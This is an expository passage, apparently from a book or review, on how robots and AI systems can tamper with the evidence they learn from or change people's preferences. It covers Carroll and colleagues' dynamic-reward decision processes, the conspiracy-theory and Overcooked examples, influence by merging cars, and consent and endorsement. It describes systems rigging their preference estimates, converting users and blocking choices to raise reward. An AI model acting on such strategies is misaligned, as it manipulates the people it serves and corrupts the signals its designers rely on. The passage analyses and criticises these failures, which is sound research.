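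$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\pi^*$ is how the person really acts and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model. $D_{KL}$ measures how much $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ differ and is zero where they agree. The bound averages this difference over the states $s$ that the person encounters.

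A robot that acts beside the person helps determine those states. In the merge example, the model is exactly right for gentle nudges, so $D_{KL}$ is 0. For hard cut-ins, $D_{KL}$ is 0.02 with yielding drivers but 1.34 with assertive ones. If hard cut-ins are rare in the test data, the model will look accurate on average, but a car that benefits from the error will then cut in often.

Engineers can check a model's predictions about braking against what drivers do, but not its conclusions about θ. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Bayesian reward learning in general. The true reward is never observed, so the designer has to specify how evidence depends on it. The usual noisily rational model does not describe evidence the agent has tampered with.

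A modest safeguard is for the car to update its belief only after manoeuvres for which engineers have tested the response model with people. The car would then learn from nudges and ignore reactions to hard cut-ins, which removes the false gain in the example. The car has to decide whether to ignore a reaction based on the manoeuvre alone. If the software could discard reactions after seeing them, it could count the drivers who brake for a nudge and drop those who do not. Its average belief in "yielding" would then rise from 0.5 to about 0.68, even with a correct response model.

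## Which preferences count when the robot can change them

A rehabilitation robot is helping a stroke patient walk again. The patient hates the hard exercises. The robot correctly predicts that the patient would value them after six weeks of being pushed and would otherwise go on hating them. It knows the patient's reward parameters θ today and under either plan, but it still cannot tell whether to push. That depends on whether today's patient or the patient in six weeks should judge the result, and even a perfect estimate of θ would not settle the question.

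Riggable learning lets a robot influence its estimate of a person's preferences so that the estimate is convenient for the robot. This section covers a different problem, in which the estimate is always accurate but the robot changes the preferences themselves.

### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues call their model of this situation a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

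$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

The set $S$ contains the physical states, $A$ contains the system's actions, and Θ contains the reward parameters the person could come to have. The transition rule $T$ gives both the next state and the next θ. Each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps taken while the person has a different θ. A person can therefore object now to something they would like after changing. θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects their evaluations, including moods and beliefs, because existing reward learning methods cannot reliably separate these from preferences.

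The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the lights of every θ the person could have, that is, if no π satisfies

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps that count.

The main example is a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Showing them gives him a second set of preferences from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to the first. The rewards per step are:

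| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Bob's first preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Judged by his later preferences | −100 | 100 |

The system should never show the user conspiracy material if his original preferences count, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. If his later preferences count instead, it should always show him the material, even if he has stopped being one. What the system should do is therefore ambiguous.

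Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over $H$ steps, showing him the theories throughout earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, and doing nothing earns $10H$. For two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. For three steps, they are 100 and 30, and the best policy for three or more steps is to convert him.

Even if Bob dreaded this enough to put the cost above 100, he would have to keep raising the figure as the horizon grew, and his later self could respond by raising his own. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Adding up the two sets of scores also assumes that one unit means the same to Bob before and after the change, which nobody knows how to check.

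A second example has the same formal structure. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. But the two cases have the same states, actions, rewards and transitions, so no rule that uses only those can treat them differently. A designer could add information that distinguishes the cases, such as whether the change came through exercise or misinformation, but would then have to decide which kinds of change are legitimate.

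Adding θ to the state to get an ordinary decision process with one reward function doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen how to score a whole history of steps and preferences, but making that choice is the problem they started with.

### Eight objectives and where they fail

They compare eight ways of making the choice.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | A case where it goes wrong |
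|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Converts Bob once three steps count |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences at the end | Converts Bob even if only one step counts |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Makes Derek an unhappy poet |
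| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Never nudges Diana |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, by current preferences | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer calls correct | Depends on the designer being right |
| Unambiguous desirability | No set of preferences may do worse than if the system did nothing | Does nothing for Bob or Diana |

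Initial reward is less safe than it looks, because a system that ignores changes in preferences can still cause them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that judges by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores each step at −10. It changes his preferences while satisfying the old ones. Judging by his natural preferences gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if left to himself.

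Optimizing for the initial reward can also lock preferences in. If engineers learn Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy material. If he drifts back by chance to the preferences he had before, the system converts him again. Periodically asking him what he wants may not help, since once converted he will say he wants more conspiracy material.

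Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to influence a person even when the person's earlier and later preferences both favor inaction. In another example, the person's first preferences give 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, and the later ones give 25 and 20. Over two steps, influencing the person and then doing nothing earns $0 + 25 = 25$, while doing nothing twice earns 10. The system changes the person because the later preferences give both actions higher scores.

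The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of never acting. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy beats for some θ without losing for another. This allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may then encourage either career. But it leaves Diana on the couch, and a personal trainer that never prompts anyone to train has no use.

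These cases show that none of the eight objectives is safe to apply everywhere, and a robot that works in people's homes will encounter situations like both Bob's and Diana's. But they are toy cases with hand-picked rewards, so we can't use them to estimate how often each objective would fail in practice.

### What a shorter horizon changes

Some researchers have proposed keeping systems short-sighted so that they have no incentive to influence people. A shorter horizon can work in two ways. If a form of influence takes ten steps, a system trained over five won't learn it. And if influence lowers reward at first and raises it later, as with Bob, a short horizon ends before the gain arrives.

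A shorter horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets the next click but erodes the user's trust in later recommendations, so a system that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait that a one-step system would serve. Lengthening the horizon can change which plan is better more than once. In an example from the paper's appendix, inaction earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for all others.

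Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences, the system can irreversibly move the person from one to the other, and it uses real-time reward. If the average reward attainable after the change is higher than the best average without it, then influencing the person is optimal once the horizon is long enough.

It can be hard to tell how short-sighted a system is. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that chooses one video at a time, always picking the one predicted to lead to the most watching time over the whole session. If engineers keep retraining its predictions on the results, and the predictions are accurate, it converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would find. The same would be true of a rehabilitation robot that chose each exercise by the patient's predicted satisfaction at the end of the month. Designers would have to check how far ahead the robot predicts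 as well as how far ahead it plans.

The 2016 driving planner planned only a short time ahead, so it could not deliberately change how drivers would feel about merging cars a month later, though it might have done so by accident. Sagheb and colleagues' planner plans across many encounters to maintain its influence on drivers, and this longer horizon also lets the car benefit from changing their attitudes.

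### A robot that decides which job you like

Carroll and colleagues carry the comparison over to *Overcooked*, the cooking game in which Hong and colleagues trained an agent to influence its partner. The person now cares about the score and also about which job they do:

$$R_\theta = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \theta \cdot [\text{onion delivered}] + (1 - \theta) \cdot [\text{plate delivered}]$$

Each bracket is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. A finished soup needs three onions and one plate, and adds 25 to the score. Doing a job makes the person like it more. After the person delivers an onion, θ moves halfway to 1, and after they deliver a plate, it moves halfway to 0.

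If a person starts at $\theta = 0$ and enjoys only plates, a robot can stand in front of the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. The first three onions are worth $0 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25$ to the person, more than the 1 that the plate would have brought, and the next three are worth about 2.8. Blocking the plates therefore scores higher under real-time reward, and also under final reward, since $\theta$ has reached 0.875 after a single soup.

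When the robot optimizes initial reward, it instead keeps the person away from the onions. Suppose the person wanders to the far corner of the kitchen and could carry an onion back with little extra effort. That one onion would move θ to 0.5 and make them keener on onion work later, which has no value under their initial preferences. So the robot blocks the way, even though the onion would have raised the score.

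The cautious objectives have a different problem here, because dividing up the work also influences the person. If the robot fetches onions, the person carries more plates and comes to like carrying them. For θ to develop as it would have without a robot, the robot would have to leave the person's share of each job almost unchanged, so it could hardly help.

Unambiguous desirability does better, though it permits more than one might expect. Suppose the person alone makes four soups, doing both jobs, and with the robot the pair makes five while the person does only one job. Judged by any fixed θ, the totals are:

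| | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Alone, both jobs | $104 + 8\theta$ |
| With the robot, person delivers onions | $125 + 15\theta$ |
| With the robot, person delivers plates | $130 - 5\theta$ |

Both kinds of help beat working alone for every θ from 0 to 1, so both pass. But a robot that forces a plate-lover onto onions by blocking the plates also passes, as long as the pair still makes five soups, because the test compares the robot only with having no robot, not with a robot that lets people choose their own job.

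In the example, people come to like whatever they do, but this is an assumption. Real players in Hong and colleagues' study changed what they did, but that does not show that they came to enjoy their new behavior.

### Is it wrong to change what people want?

Sagheb and colleagues think influence is inevitable wherever robots and people interact, and that it should be regulated. A car that always drives aggressively may make people near it defensive, and a car that always yields may make them aggressive. This is a strong argument against treating inaction as neutral. Even a car that waits politely at every merge affects how people drive, so "what would have happened without influence" has no obvious meaning on a road the car is already using.

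However, they use "regulation" to mean that the robot controls its influence through its own planning. Their framework maximises the robot's long-term reward, and the person's interests count only as far as the designer has written them into that reward. In their driving study, maximising the reward meant slowing people down. A planner must model its effects on people to limit them, but it can use the same model just as well to exploit those effects.

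Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, worry that robots can change the preferences they are trying to learn. Robots learn preferences to adapt their behaviour, the adapted behaviour changes what people do, and what people do can create new preferences as well as express old ones. A robot might then make people more predictable, because predictable people are easier to serve. The bonus for certainty in the probing planners had the same flaw, since a car could earn it by making all drivers alike. Franklin and Ashton argue that a robot's physical presence makes the danger greater than with a screen, citing studies in which people followed health instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots.

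Their conclusion that any change in behaviour brings new preferences goes too far. A driver can brake in response to a nudge and still want the same things afterwards, and the studies they cite measured compliance and liking more than lasting changes in taste. The evidence on physical presence is also mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reviews some studies in which people trusted a robot no more than its virtual counterpart, and another in which students learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from one on a screen or a voice alone. Where physical presence does add influence, that influence can also be used for good purposes.

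One argument for letting robots change people's preferences is that a tutor, therapist or physiotherapist who left every preference as it was would often be failing at the job. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational or therapeutic system. Andriella and colleagues consider influence manipulative when it exploits how people think and feel mainly to benefit the system or its designers. They consider it potentially acceptable when it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal.

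By that standard, a robot can manipulate someone by never challenging them. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a therapy robot that sticks to exercises a patient finds comfortable and avoids harder ones the patient needs, because this keeps engagement high, which the robot measures as success.

### Consent, reversibility and later endorsement

Consent works fairly well for the rehabilitation robot. At the start of treatment, the patient can agree to be pushed on bad days and set limits. But Andriella and colleagues warn that people usually consent to the sensors and seldom learn what the system will infer from the data. A patient's consent to a camera does not cover letting the robot detect low moods and time its encouragement to them.

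The merging car can hardly rely on consent. Its passenger may have accepted terms of use, but the driver in the next lane has agreed to nothing and cannot opt out of the encounter. Explaining the car's methods to the public might also stop them from working. In studies by Sagheb and colleagues, the controllers that kept their influence were hard to anticipate, and the researchers suggest that people plan around a robot when they can anticipate it. If a robot's influence depends on people not understanding it, they cannot give informed consent to that influence.

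**Reversibility** is often a modest requirement for short encounters. Andriella and colleagues expect brief effects to fade and repeated ones to become entrenched. The rehabilitation robot, however, is supposed to produce a lasting change, and the treatment would have failed if the patient lost all interest in walking when the robot left. The patient's reliance on the robot is what should be reversible. Andriella and colleagues mention a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal, and argue that designers should plan for a robot's withdrawal from the beginning.

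In the car example, the test depends on what counts as a single act of influence. The driver brakes, the car merges, and ten seconds later everything is as it was, so each nudge passes the test. But a hundred such nudges may leave the driver permanently more aggressive, and a company that checked its manoeuvres one at a time would still approve all of them.

**Later endorsement** is the test of whether people are glad of the change afterwards. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Bob's conversion passes this test because he is delighted with it afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge can itself cause people to approve of it, and asks for agreement both before and after. Unambiguous desirability generalises his condition to long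 sequences of actions.

The stricter test protects Bob, but its result for the patient depends on which moment counts as "before", because the patient wants to be pushed on the first day of treatment but not halfway through a painful session. Pettigrew's version helps a little, because he asks about people's overall judgement, which can give weight to what they valued earlier and will value later. A patient in pain may hate the exercise and still agree, all things considered, that the robot should insist. Another may decide that walking is no longer worth the pain, and a robot that dismissed this as the result of a bad day would be overruling a considered decision. Andriella and colleagues recommend that patients, clinicians and ethicists settle in advance when needs may override preferences, and warn that a robot which overrides preferences routinely becomes paternalistic. In their example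 of a robot for cognitive training, users can refuse its recommendations and switch off its adaptation, and therapists regularly inspect what it has inferred about each user.

On the road, the driver's endorsement would not be enough even if the car could ask for it. A driver whom robot cars have made more aggressive may be content with the new habit, and may even agree that the old one was too timid, but the cyclists and other motorists who now get less room had no say in the change. The car's influence is also much harder to defend than that of the physiotherapist's robot, because the car changes the driver for its passenger's benefit. Getting a driver to brake once is justifiable, since human drivers do this to one another all the time, but it would be hard to justify a plan that depended on changing the driver's habits.
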